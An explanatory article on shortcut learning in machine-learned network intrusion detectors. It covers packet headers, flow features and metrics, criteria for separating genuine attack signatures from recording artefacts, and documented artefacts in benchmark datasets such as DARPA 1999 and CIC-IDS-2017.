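# Shortcut learning in network intrusion detection: attack signatures and header artefacts

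## Packets, flows and the classifiers that read them

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic and labels it as benign or as an attack. The detectors discussed here learned to do this from labelled examples, and they often score 99% or more on public benchmarks. A detector could reach such a score by learning what attacks look like or, if every attack in the benchmark came from one machine, by learning to recognise that machine. The latter is an example of shortcut learning, which means separating attacks from benign traffic by traces of how the data was generated or recorded rather than by what the attacks do. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a packet contains, who wrote each value in it, and what remains of it by the time it reaches a classifier.

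### One packet from the outside in

Computers exchange data over a network in packets. A packet is a series of headers, which hold control information, followed by the payload, which is the data the sender wants to deliver. For example, a browser's 300-byte request to a web server typically occupies 366 bytes on an Ethernet network, because the Ethernet header adds 14 bytes, the IP header 20 and the TCP header 32.

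Researchers record packets with a capture program such as tcpdump, which adds information of its own. *PCAP Capture File Format* (Harris and Richardson, 2026) describes the format that tcpdump writes, in which 16 bytes before each packet give the time of capture, the number of bytes captured and the packet's original length. The two lengths differ if the program kept only the start of a long packet. These values come from the capturing machine, not from the network. Each file also has a link type, a number for the kind of header with which its packets begin, and all packets in a file must have the same link type. In the registry of IANA, the body that keeps the internet's lists of assigned numbers, type 1 stands for Ethernet and type 101 for IP packets without a link-layer header. One recording may therefore have an Ethernet header on every packet, while another has none.

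The Ethernet header consists of a destination hardware address, a source hardware address and a two-byte code for the protocol that follows. The addresses apply to a single link. Every router on the way replaces them, so a packet from a distant host arrives with the last router's hardware address as its source.

Next comes the IP header, which the sender's operating system normally fills in. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) specifies its fields. The total length covers the IP header and everything after it, 352 bytes in the example. The protocol field identifies the next header, with 6 meaning TCP. The source and destination addresses identify the two endpoints. The time to live, or TTL, limits how long a packet can circulate. The sender chooses a starting value, every router subtracts at least one, and a router discards the packet when its TTL reaches zero. Linux usually starts at 64 and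 Windows at 128, so a packet that arrives with a TTL of 61 has probably come from a Linux machine three routers away. Because the TTL changes at each hop, each router also has to recompute the header's checksum, a short sum used to detect transmission errors in the header.

The TCP header carries the information used to manage a connection between two programs. Its fields, specified in Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, begin with two port numbers. The destination port identifies the service (80 or 443 for the web), while the client's operating system usually picks the source port from a range of temporary numbers. The sequence number gives the position of the payload's first byte in the data stream, counted from an initial value that the sending system chooses for the connection. The acknowledgement number is the sequence number of the next byte expected from the other side. Eight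 one-bit flags follow, including SYN, which opens a connection, FIN, which marks the end of the sender's data, and RST, which aborts the connection. The window size is the amount of data that the packet's sender has room to receive, and depends largely on how its operating system manages memory.

TCP options come last, and not every packet has them. In the example they take up 12 bytes, ten for the timestamps option and two for padding. *TCP Extensions for High Performance* (Borman, 2014) defines this option as a pair of numbers, the current value of the sender's timestamp clock and a recent clock value received from the other side. Once both sides agree to use the option, every packet of the connection must carry it, except those that reset the connection. The clock must advance roughly in step with real time, though it need not show the time of day, so packets that one machine sends close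 together usually carry similar values.

The payload comes from the application and is now mostly encrypted. The operating system usually sets the TTL, the window and the sequence number, but many port scanners and flooding tools build their own packets, so the tool's developer chooses these values. The same field can therefore reflect the attack tool in one recording and only the attacker's operating system in another.

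### How packets become model input

Most classifiers need a fixed-length list of numbers, but packets vary in length and kind. Researchers commonly handle this in three ways.

The oldest approach is to summarise each flow. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) defines a flow by five values: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A program called a flow meter groups all packets that share these values within a time window, usually putting both directions of a conversation into one record, and computes statistics over the group. If the browser's connection begins with three setup packets of 74, 74 and 66 bytes, followed by the 366-byte request, all within 20.5 milliseconds, the flow so far has a duration of 20.5 milliseconds, a mean packet length of 145 bytes, a SYN count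 of 2 and an ACK count of 3. CICFlowMeter, a popular flow meter, produces about 80 such numbers. The choice of features is not standardised. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, found some with only 10 to 15 features and others with more than 100.

Flow statistics discard most individual header values, but they depend on the meter's settings. If a conversation pauses for longer than the meter's idle timeout (typically 15 to 30 seconds on busy networks, according to Pekár and colleagues), the meter closes the record and starts a new one. One long session can then appear in the data as two short ones, the second without an opening SYN.

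Another approach skips the summary and gives a neural network the first few hundred bytes of the packet or flow, each as a number from 0 to 255, so nobody has to choose features. The drawback is that a position in the input has no fixed meaning. In the example packet, the TTL is the 23rd byte, after 14 bytes of Ethernet header and eight of IP header. Without the Ethernet header, as in a recording of link type 101, the 23rd byte is the first half of the destination port. A fully connected network has separate weights for each input position, so it applies what it learned about TTLs to ports. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at many positions, which makes them less sensitive to such shifts, though their final layers often depend on position as well. The first byte is also enough to tell the two kinds of recording apart, because an IPv4 packet with no Ethernet header and no IP options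 always begins with the byte 69, whereas an Ethernet frame begins with part of a hardware address.

In *New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis*, Holland, Feamster and colleagues (2020) tried to keep the raw data while giving every position in it a fixed meaning. They point out that fields misalign even within a single recording, because TCP packets and packets of UDP, a simpler protocol with an 8-byte header, have different fields after the IP header, and because IP options shift everything after them. Their tool, nPrint, reserves one feature for each bit of a header at its maximum size: 480 for IPv4, 480 for TCP, 64 for UDP and 64 for ICMP, the protocol for error messages. If a packet lacks a header, nPrint fills that header's features with −1 to distinguish an absent header from bits that are 0. For the example packet, 160 of the IPv4 features and 256 of the TCP features hold real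 bits, zeros fill the rest of those two blocks, and all 128 UDP and ICMP features hold −1.

The main benefit here is that an analyst can trace each feature back to a specific bit of a named field. The representation also preserves the order of TCP options, which differs between operating systems. Holland and colleagues counted 10 distinct orders in one dataset and 59 in another. They include every header bit because they think a model can often learn which ones matter. This is risky for intrusion detection, since the bits that best separate the classes in a dataset may have nothing to do with attacks.

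### Training and scoring a detector

In supervised training, an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs mostly match the correct labels for many example inputs. The model may be a decision tree, which is a hierarchy of if/else conditions on single features, a random forest, which combines the votes of many such trees, or a neural network. The algorithm can use any feature that reduces errors, whether or not a security expert would consider it relevant.

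A model can match its training labels by memorising them, so researchers score it on a test set held back from training. Pekár and colleagues describe a split of 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing as common, and note that most studies assign the examples at random. The table below shows invented results for 10,000 test flows, including 100 attacks.

| | Labelled attack | Labelled benign |
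|---|---|---|
| **Actual attack** | 90 | 10 |
| **Actual benign** | 99 | 9,801 |

This is a confusion matrix, and all the usual measures come from its four cells. Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 98.9%. That sounds excellent until one considers that a detector which never raised an alarm would reach 99%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 90 / (90 + 99), or 0.48. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.90. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean,

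F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.62. One can do the same sum with benign traffic as the class of interest and get 0.99. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, 0.81 in this case. A rare attack type counts for as much in it as the benign majority, so it drops sharply when a model fails on a small class, and a study that reports only accuracy may conceal such a failure.

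Precision in the table is low because attacks are rare. Goldschmidt and Chudá make the same point with a better detector. If it catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign samples, and there are 100 benign samples for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. In real networks, attacks can be even rarer. All of these measures also count right and wrong answers without showing how the model reached them, and that limitation matters more here.

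### Hand-written rules

The established alternative is a rule-based system such as Snort or Suricata, which are open-source programs that compare traffic with a large collection of rules. A rule might raise an alarm for any TCP packet to port 80 whose payload contains the path of a server's password file. The person who wrote the rule decided that the path matters and the TTL does not, and anyone who doubts an alarm can look up the rule that triggered it. A rule can still be bad, for example if it fires on a single harmless address, but people can find the mistake by reading the rule.

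Practitioners often call such a rule a signature. For learned detectors, the relevant meaning of "attack signature" is the traffic pattern itself, whether or not a rule for it exists. The pattern results from how the attack or its tool works, so it recurs when somebody runs the attack elsewhere.

People must write and maintain rules, and rules that match patterns in the payload are of little use once the payload is encrypted. Learned detectors are meant to avoid both problems, but they are harder to read than rules. Operators have been slow to accept this trade-off. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá, only a fraction of monitoring and threat detection teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s, although it dominates the research.

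### The benchmarks

Much of that research uses a few public datasets, most of them recorded in laboratories. For DARPA 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the network of an air force base and ran attacks against it over several weeks. NSL-KDD (2009) is a cleaned-up set of connection records derived from a similar exercise the laboratory ran in 1998. For UNSW-NB15 (2015), researchers at the University of New South Wales used a commercial traffic generator to produce normal activity and nine families of attack. CIC-IDS-2017 contains five days of traffic from a test network at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, with attacks at scheduled times. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the same institute and Canada's Communications Security Establishment built a larger network on Amazon's cloud. ISCX VPN-nonVPN (2016) contains traffic from ordinary applications such as chat and video streaming, inside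 and outside an encrypted tunnel, but no attacks. Researchers use it to test traffic classifiers of the same designs.

High scores on these datasets are common. Holland and colleagues separated attacks from benign traffic in a version of CIC-IDS-2017 with a balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) of 99.9%, using five packets at a time. They also trained a model on CIC-IDS-2017 to identify which of three operating systems the sender was running, and it reached 99.5% using a single packet. If the attacking machines in a dataset run a different operating system from the others, a model could separate much of the attack traffic from benign traffic by recognising the operating system, and the scores alone would not show whether it had done so.

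### Shortcut learning in general

The difficulty also arises outside networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected cases from many fields and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one case, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on images from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because some hospitals had much more pneumonia than others, the classifier could use the hospital to predict the diagnosis without learning much about lungs.

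An ordinary test set cannot reveal this shortcut. If researchers split the images at random, the tokens predict the diagnosis equally well in the training and test sets. Unlike an overfitted model, which has memorised accidents of its training examples and does badly on held-out ones, a model that relies on a shortcut passes the held-out test. Researchers can distinguish the shortcut from the intended solution only by using data that differ systematically from the training data, such as scans from another hospital. Geirhos and colleagues observe that a larger dataset does not necessarily help, because a systematic bias can persist however many examples one collects.

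In network data, the equivalent of the metal token is an artefact, a pattern that separates attack from benign traffic only because of how people generated, recorded, processed or labelled the dataset. An artefact becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to make decisions. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts slightly differently, making failure under new conditions part of the definition. For header fields, it is more useful to treat failure as a separate claim, because a detector that relies on the attacker's TTL will keep working as long as new attacks arrive with the same TTL.

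## What separates an attack signature from an artefact

Whether a pattern in traffic is an attack signature or an artefact depends on what causes it. Suppose attack flows in a dataset nearly always last longer than benign ones. If the attack works by holding connections open, the long duration is a signature and will recur wherever somebody runs the attack. If the lab processed its benign traffic with a flow meter that splits long sessions sooner than the one it used for attack traffic, the difference is an artefact, though the durations in the dataset could be identical in both cases.

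Attack signatures and artefacts are properties of the data, whereas a shortcut exists only once a model uses an artefact. Geirhos and colleagues call the artefact a "shortcut opportunity". *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which a large share of the attacks comes from one network region. The region is a shortcut opportunity, and a model that learns to flag its range of IP addresses is using a shortcut.

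### The charge in four steps

Someone who accuses a detector of shortcut learning is making an argument, which in full runs as follows.

1. The field predicts the label in this dataset.
2. The link between field and label comes from the recording, not from the attack.
3. The trained model uses the field.
4. Therefore, detection will fail wherever the link is absent.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Counting can show that a field predicts the label. Showing where that link comes from requires knowing how the lab worked. Finding out whether the model uses the field requires examining the model itself, because a model may learn to rely on other features even when this field separates the classes perfectly.

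Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, treat a field in encrypted traffic as suspicious if it is strongly associated with the label, has no protocol-level connection to it and behaves differently across datasets. They regard the association as necessary for a shortcut but not sufficient. However, it is not always necessary. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy model of language to show that a label can depend on a feature that is uncorrelated with it. Something similar can happen with packets. Suppose one attacking machine has a TTL of 61 and a large window, another has a TTL of 125 and a small window, and the benign machines have the opposite pairings in equal numbers. Neither field predicts the label alone, but together they predict it perfectly.

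The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the model also has no other cue that is sufficient for the right decision. For example, two detectors might both use the TTL and the packet rate to recognise a flood. The first raises an alarm if the TTL is below 65 or the rate exceeds 1,000 packets per second. It will still catch a flood from a Windows machine, although it will also raise false alarms on harmless Linux traffic. The second requires both conditions, so it misses the Windows flood even though the rate alone was enough to identify it. The result therefore depends on how the trained model combines its cues, as well as on whether the data contain a good one.

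Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, show that a dataset can contain many spare cues. They examined 3.6 million flows from a test network of internet-connected devices. Excluding attacks that intercept other machines' traffic, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine, so its address was almost enough to identify them. Yet when they deleted all six host identifiers and retrained, the macro-F1 of a boosted decision tree model fell only from 88.4% to 88.1%. Using only measures of flow behaviour, such as volume and timing, their three nonlinear models still detected more than 99.8% of denial-of-service and scanning flows. They detected none of the DNS beaconing, in which an infected device covertly contacts its controller through domain-name lookups, although recall for that attack had been 27.8% with contextual fields. The further premise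 can therefore be false for one attack and true for another in the same dataset.

Roy and Minu's results show what models can achieve when retrained on the remaining fields, but not how the original model would have responded if the attacker's address had changed. The remaining fields can also contain other artefacts. When Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, altered the three header bytes that seemed to explain a VPN classifier's decisions, its F1 score stayed at 0.955 because other header bytes also separated the classes.

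### Stability across networks

One way to make "comes from the recording" precise is to ask whether the link survives a change of network. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the idea simply: treat a correlation as causal if it holds during both training and testing, and as spurious if it does not. Let Y be the label, X the field and E the environment, meaning the network, machines and recording set-up behind a dataset. In the definition given by *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), X is stable if

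P(Y | X, E = e) = P(Y | X, E = e′) for all environments e and e′,

and unstable if this probability depends on the environment. A signature should be stable and an artefact should not.

Imagine a lab in which half of the flows are attacks, all attacks arrive with a TTL of 64 or less, and only 2% of benign flows do. The probability that a flow with such a TTL is an attack is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or 0.98. Now take an office where half of the computers run Linux and attackers use all kinds of machines, so that half of the attacks and half of the benign flows have a low TTL. If half of the flows are still attacks, the probability drops to 0.50, so the TTL no longer helps to identify them.

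The definition needs an amendment before it fits network traffic, because attacks are far more common in most benchmarks than in real networks. By Bayes' rule,

odds(attack | field) = odds(attack) × P(field | attack) / P(field | benign).

A genuine signature might appear in 90% of attack flows and 0.1% of benign flows. If one flow in 100 is an attack, a flow with the signature is an attack with probability 0.90. If one flow in 10,000 is an attack, the probability is 0.08, although only the base rate has changed. One should therefore compare P(label | field) between networks at the same share of attacks, or compare the ratio at the end of the formula, which does not depend on that share.

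Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, measured a large shift in P(field | attack). They trained small detectors on one industrial dataset and tested them on two others. To stop the models from memorising port numbers, they replaced each port with one of four broad categories. Two of the best models then relied mostly on these categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training dataset's attacks as in one test dataset's attacks, and 435 times as common as in the other's. The criterion can separate signatures from artefacts only if the attack stays the same, but the three datasets contain different attacks, so part of the shift may reflect what the attackers did rather than how the traffic was recorded.

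In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) propose a training method that looks for relationships that stay the same across environments. In their simplest example, a quantity X₁ causes Y, which in turn causes X₂. When the variance of the noise in X₁ and Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both, while the coefficient for X₂ alone changes from 0.952 to 0.976. The method searches for a representation of the data on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment, which excludes X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that pooling and shuffling data from several sources removes the information about how relationships varied between them.

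Their connection between stability and causes does not apply directly to packets. An attack causes its packets, so nearly every useful header field is an effect of the label, like X₂. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) handles such cases by separating the effects of a label that the environment also influences from those it does not. On this view, a signature is an effect of the attack that is the same on any network.

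*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that invariant risk minimization only works if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments. If every lab launched its attacks from Kali Linux, a Linux distribution for security testing, a starting TTL of 64 would look like a stable property of attacks no matter how many datasets one compared.

### Two swaps

So statistics from existing recordings cannot by themselves distinguish an attack signature from an artefact. Eisenstein reaches the same conclusion about language, where nearly every input feature correlates with the label and domain knowledge is needed to identify the harmful correlations. A thought experiment helps to apply domain knowledge to network traffic.

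A typical lab dataset contains attacks from the attacker's machine and harmless traffic from other machines, so a rule that detects the attack and a rule that detects the attacker's machine always give the same result. Two combinations are missing. The first would be the same attack, run with the same tool and settings but from a machine with a different operating system and address, at a different distance, on another day and with another capture set-up. The second would be harmless activity, such as browsing a website, on the attacker's original machine, recorded exactly as before.

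An attack signature is still present when the attack is launched from another machine, and it is absent when the attacker's machine sends harmless traffic. An artefact belongs to the machine, so it disappears in the first case and remains in the second. A model that relies only on the artefact therefore misses the attack when it comes from another machine and raises a false alarm when the original machine sends harmless traffic. Researchers who test only new attacks will see the misses but not the false alarms.

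### Hard cases

Real fields give less tidy results.

| Pattern | Same attack, another machine | Harmless traffic, attacker's machine |
|---|---|---|
| TTL of 61 | Usually changes | Stays |
| Destination port 22 in SSH password guessing | Stays | Absent, except in ordinary SSH logins |
| Unfinished connections in a SYN flood | Stay | Absent |
| Oversized Heartbleed response | Stays | Absent |
| Fixed header value from a scanning tool | Stays if the tool is the same | Absent unless the tool runs |

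The TTL comes closest to a pure artefact. In CIC-IDS-2017 it separates the classes largely because, as Jacobs and colleagues found, the attackers sat outside the monitored network and the benign hosts inside. In other settings, the TTL is real evidence. Traceroute, which can map the route into a network, works by sending packets with TTLs of 1, 2, 3 and so on, each of which triggers an error message from a router one step further away. The TTL can also help expose forged source addresses, for example when a packet with an address from the next building has a TTL typical of another continent.

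Port 22 is where servers normally accept SSH connections, which people use to log in to remote machines. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a small decision tree from a classifier trained on CIC-IDS-2017 and found that it identified SSH password guessing by the destination port, which they called a likely shortcut. Unlike the TTL, though, the port is relevant to the attack. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes a feature's relation to the label with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a good model should depend on it, but only together with other features.

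Password-guessing attacks on SSH target port 22, unless an administrator has moved the service to another port. But most connections to port 22 are ordinary logins, so a detector that raises an alarm whenever it sees that port has learned a shortcut. A detector that looks for dozens of short connections to port 22 within a minute is using an attack signature that includes the port.

In a SYN flood, the attacker sends many requests to open a connection and never completes any of them, which fills the server's table of half-open connections. The unfinished connections are a genuine signature because they are how the attack works. Missing replies from the server are more ambiguous. The server may have stopped answering because its table is full, or the lab may have recorded a link that carried only incoming packets. In the second case, the missing replies would be an artefact if the lab recorded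 its benign traffic on a link that carried both directions. The imagined move to another machine therefore has to include a new capture set-up.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The attacker sends a short "heartbeat" message that claims to be much larger than it is, and a vulnerable server returns the claimed number of bytes, including data from its own memory. The oversized response is therefore the leak itself. In the tree that Jacobs and colleagues extracted, one condition identified all Heartbleed flows: the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes. Although this condition resembles an attack signature, its threshold is eight times the usual limit for an Ethernet packet. The capturing machine's network card or driver had presumably merged several packets before the capture program recorded them. Without merging, the same leak would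 stay below the threshold. The classifier also missed all 1,000 new attacks with similarly large packets when Jacobs and colleagues closed each connection promptly, so it did not rely on size alone.

Scanning tools leave traces that are harder to classify. Mirai, a program that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers in 2016, searched for new victims with SYN packets whose sequence number equalled the destination address. ZMap, a scanner popular with both researchers and attackers, for years wrote 54321 into the identification field of every IP header. Masscan, another scanner, calculates that field from the destination address, the port and the sequence number. The scans would have worked just as well if the developers had chosen other values.

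These accidents are still strong evidence. Operating systems choose initial sequence numbers more or less at random, so only about one ordinary packet in 4.3 billion fits Mirai's pattern. If identification values are evenly spread, about one packet in 65,536 has ZMap's value of 54321. Such values qualify as signatures because the definition covers the attack's tool as well as the attack. But the two swaps change neither the tool nor its user's purpose. The same scan run with different software lacks ZMap's value, and a developer can remove the value by editing a line of code. A university that surveys the internet with ZMap produces it without any hostile intent. The value is therefore a signature of ZMap, and it is also a signature of an attack only if the labels count every ZMap scan as an attack.

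Whether a field is an artefact depends on the attack, the label and the recording. Wang and colleagues criticise, on similar grounds, the common practice of deleting a fixed list of suspect fields from every dataset. The hard cases suggest that such a list can remove fields that carry a real attack signature and keep fields that are artefacts.

### Failures with similar symptoms

Other problems can make a detector with an excellent benchmark score perform poorly in use, and they need different remedies. Overfitting is the easiest to rule out, because an ordinary held-out test exposes it.

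Label leakage means that the input contains the answer, or something derived from it. Roy and Minu deleted 17 columns to prevent this, including identifiers of the capture files and a start time from the ground-truth annotations. Live traffic does not include such columns. It always has a TTL, but the TTL no longer predicts the label there. The distinction is less clear if a dataset's creators label flows by the attacker's IP address, because the address is then both an ordinary header field and the source of the label.

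Concept drift is a change in the world after training. For example, attackers may switch to a new tool, so a genuine signature no longer appears. Rerunning the original attack from a different machine could distinguish drift from a shortcut, because a detector that fails only because attackers changed tools would still catch the original attack.

Underspecification concerns the training procedure, not one particular model. Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, in *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)*, call a procedure underspecified if it tends to return many distinct models with equally strong test scores. A neural network trained twice from different random starting points might rely on the TTL the first time and on the packet rate the second. The scores would be the same, but only the model that uses the TTL has a shortcut. Willinger and colleagues liken shortcut learning to cheating, failure on new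 kinds of data to rote learning, and the use of spurious correlations to lucky guesses. This comparison is hard to apply. Jacobs and colleagues classified the TTL in CIC-IDS-2017 as a spurious correlation and the misaligned header bytes in the VPN dataset as shortcut learning, although both are artefacts that a model used.

Evasion requires an adversary who deliberately changes traffic to get past a detector. A detector can rely on a good signature and still be easy to evade, for example if an attacker can slow a scan until it falls below the alarm threshold. An attacker cannot choose the link type of the defender's capture file, so they cannot manipulate a shortcut based on it. Hakim and colleagues tested four detectors for both weaknesses and found that resistance to manipulated inputs was unrelated to performance on other networks, but four models are too few to establish this in general.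 Geirhos and colleagues do see some overlap between the two weaknesses in image recognition, where tiny manipulations can work by altering highly predictive patterns that people cannot see.

### A detector that stays on one network

The argument so far depends on the detector having to cope with new conditions. A company that trains a detector on its own traffic and uses it only there might reasonably object to giving up any cue that works.

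This objection has some theoretical support. According to *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a predictor that uses only stable features is unlikely to be the best one in any given environment. The paper's main example uses handwritten digits whose shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time. Colour is more reliable than shape in some environments but misleading in others, so a model that adjusts its use of colour to the current environment can outperform one that uses shape alone. Network defenders also adjust to their environment. If only one workstation in a factory ever sends commands to a certain controller, a command from any other address should raise an alarm, even though the workstation's address is uninformative in another factory.

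But the factory rule describes the company's own machines, which it can list and control. The company does not choose an attacker's operating system or location, and both may change from one attacker to the next. Recorded traffic can also differ from the network's usual traffic. If staff stage all the training attacks from one laptop on one afternoon, the model can learn to recognise that laptop and the time of the recording.

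The dataset that Roy and Minu examined shows the problem with using the time of recording as a cue. Its creators recorded the dedicated benign traffic and each type of attack in separate periods. When Roy and Minu added raw timestamps to the behavioural features, the average macro-F1 of the boosted trees rose from 92.6% to 99.3%, although no capture contributed to both training and testing. Those dates will never recur, so the gain would disappear the next day, even on the same network. Even the method proposed in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* for exploiting unstable cues starts from predictions based on stable ones, so a defender would need a signature before safely using an artefact.

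A cue that keeps predicting attacks may still be of little use to the person who receives the alarm. Sommer and Paxson (2010) called this problem the semantic gap in *Outside the Closed World*, which is mainly about anomaly detectors. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and score new events by how far they depart from it. A high score means that an event is unusual, but a new backup server or a misconfigured printer can be as unusual as an attack. The operator needs to know whether the event is an attack and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson retell a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs, until it emerged that the tank photographs all had cloudy skies. They urge researchers to find out what a detector can detect and why, even if it scores well.

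Training on labelled attacks narrows the gap, because the labels at least refer to attacks, but learning a shortcut widens it again. If an alarm is based on fifty failed logins in a minute, the operator has an account to protect and an address to block. If it is based on a TTL of 61, the operator learns only that the sender is probably a Linux machine three routers away, which may be equally true of many legitimate machines.

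## How artefacts enter intrusion datasets

Laboratories made most public intrusion datasets by staging attacks, capturing the packets, grouping them into flows and labelling the flows. Researchers have documented faults at each of these stages. A fault that affects attack and benign traffic alike does not produce an artefact, because it does not help a model tell them apart.

### Why researchers stage traffic

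Real traffic would avoid some of these faults, but few organisations can share it. Mahoney and Chan (2003) note in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data* that public collections of real traffic usually exclude payloads because they may contain private emails and passwords. Goldschmidt and Chudá add that replacing IP addresses makes the data less useful, and that a busy network may carry too much traffic to record in full, which leaves incomplete flows.

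Real traffic is also hard to label. Even experts struggle to say whether a given connection was an attack, and different detectors disagree. Labelling all traffic from an infected machine as malicious mislabels the harmless traffic the machine still sends. In a testbed, the lab knows which machine attacked which and when, and it can publish every packet.

Lincoln Laboratory designed DARPA 1999 with considerable care, modelling the mix of protocols and the hourly traffic volumes on a real air force base and composing artificial emails from statistics on which English words follow one another. A critique carried by the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2007) notes that researchers kept using the data, despite known problems, because they had nothing better. Often the realistic alternative to a flawed testbed was no shared benchmark. That is a good reason to use testbeds in general, but a lab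 can protect privacy without attacking only one web page or running its attacks from a separate set of machines.

### Separate machines for the attacks

DARPA 1999 consists of five weeks of traffic. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the first and third weeks contain no attacks, so that developers could train anomaly detectors on them. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types (*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*).

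Mahoney and Chan developed PHAD, a detector that learns the normal values of 34 header fields and raises an alarm at new ones. During development, they noticed that it found many attacks by their TTL alone. KDnuggets reports that malicious packets always had a TTL of 126 or 253, whereas nearly all benign packets had 127 or 254. An extra router would cause this difference of one. Mahoney and Chan believe that the lab generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even where both used the same IP address.

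To test how well a detector could perform by exploiting such accidents, they built one that "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte of each incoming packet that opens a TCP connection, records which values occur in the attack-free third week, and raises an alarm in the last two weeks whenever a new value appears. They then repeated the test after mixing an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university web server into both the training and the test data. The table gives the results for 177 attacks.

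| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks detected / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Source address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| TCP options, first three bytes | 15 / 2 | 0 / 1 |

One byte of the source address was enough to detect 45% of the attacks in the simulated traffic. The four best systems in the official evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms.

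The single byte worked because the simulated network had so few machines. In the two attack-free weeks, incoming connections came from only 29 addresses, compared with 24,924 at the university. The simulated packets had nine different TTLs, and the real ones had 177. Mahoney and Chan found little wrong with the individual machines. Connections opened by the simulated Solaris server looked almost the same as those from the university's real one. But with so few sources, almost any new source was an anomaly, even on a public web server, where new visitors are normal.

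More elaborate detectors relied on the same artefacts. PHAD detected 76 attacks in the simulated traffic and 18, 32 and 25 in three mixtures. Detections based mainly on the TTL fell from 36 in the simulated traffic to 2 in the third mixture. Mahoney and Chan also judged whether each detection made sense given how the attack works. They counted an unusual TTL as legitimate only for port sweeps, because the tool used for those has to set the field itself. By this standard, 41% of PHAD's detections were legitimate before mixing and 76% afterwards.

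However, the drop from 76 to 25 overstates the effect of the artefacts, because real traffic also produces more false alarms, which makes detection harder in general. PHAD lost 12 of its 31 legitimate detections too. Mahoney and Chan judged legitimacy themselves, and they call their criteria somewhat subjective. Still, the TTL detections nearly vanished, and the lab's use of separate machines explains why they had occurred.

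The same kind of fault recurs in UNSW-NB15, published 16 years after the DARPA data was recorded. In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, Flood (2025) reports that the protocol and the TTL together separate the dataset's attack traffic from its benign traffic with 98% accuracy. For the Exploits class of attacks, Flood traces this to the attacked machines running a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received benign traffic.

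### One tool, one page

Flooding attacks are naturally repetitive, but a lab can make them uniform in ways unrelated to the attack. In CIC-IDS-2017, every denial-of-service attack requested the default page of the Apache web server. As a result, the total size of the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of cases, leaving aside errors in the flow records. No benign flow had this size.

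The reply size is an artefact under the two-swap test, because the same attack on another page would produce a different size and a harmless visit to the default page would produce the same size. This artefact also makes the dataset unsuitable for comparing detectors. LUCID, a convolutional network for detecting flooding, uses ten features from each of the first ten packets of a flow, and reached an F1 score of 0.997 when Flood reran it. A random forest with three features (total TCP size, total packet size and duration) reached the same score. LUCID's extra detail may be worthwhile on other networks, but results on this dataset cannot establish that.

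Benign traffic can be just as uniform. Flood notes that the file transfers in CIC-IDS-2017 consist of several thousand downloads of one text file, a copy of Wikipedia's article on encryption.

The lab could have added variety without much difficulty. Flood generated new flooding traffic with 60 combinations of page size (1 to 10 megabytes) and attacker bandwidth (1 to 50 megabits per second). In the original dataset's traffic from Hulk, a flooding tool, 98% of sampled pairs of flows in the most uniform cluster were nearly identical, compared with 62% in the new traffic. The uniformity therefore came largely from the lab's choices rather than from flooding itself.

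### Where and when the lab recorded

Recordings of identical traffic can differ depending on where the capture program ran. The program may store Ethernet headers for only one class of traffic, as happened in ISCX VPN-nonVPN. Checksums can also differ, because many operating systems leave the network card to calculate them. A capture program on the sending machine copies each packet before the card does this, so it records wrong checksums, while a program at a router records correct ones. If a lab captured attacks on the attacker's machine and benign traffic at a router, wrong checksums would distinguish the attacks from the benign traffic.

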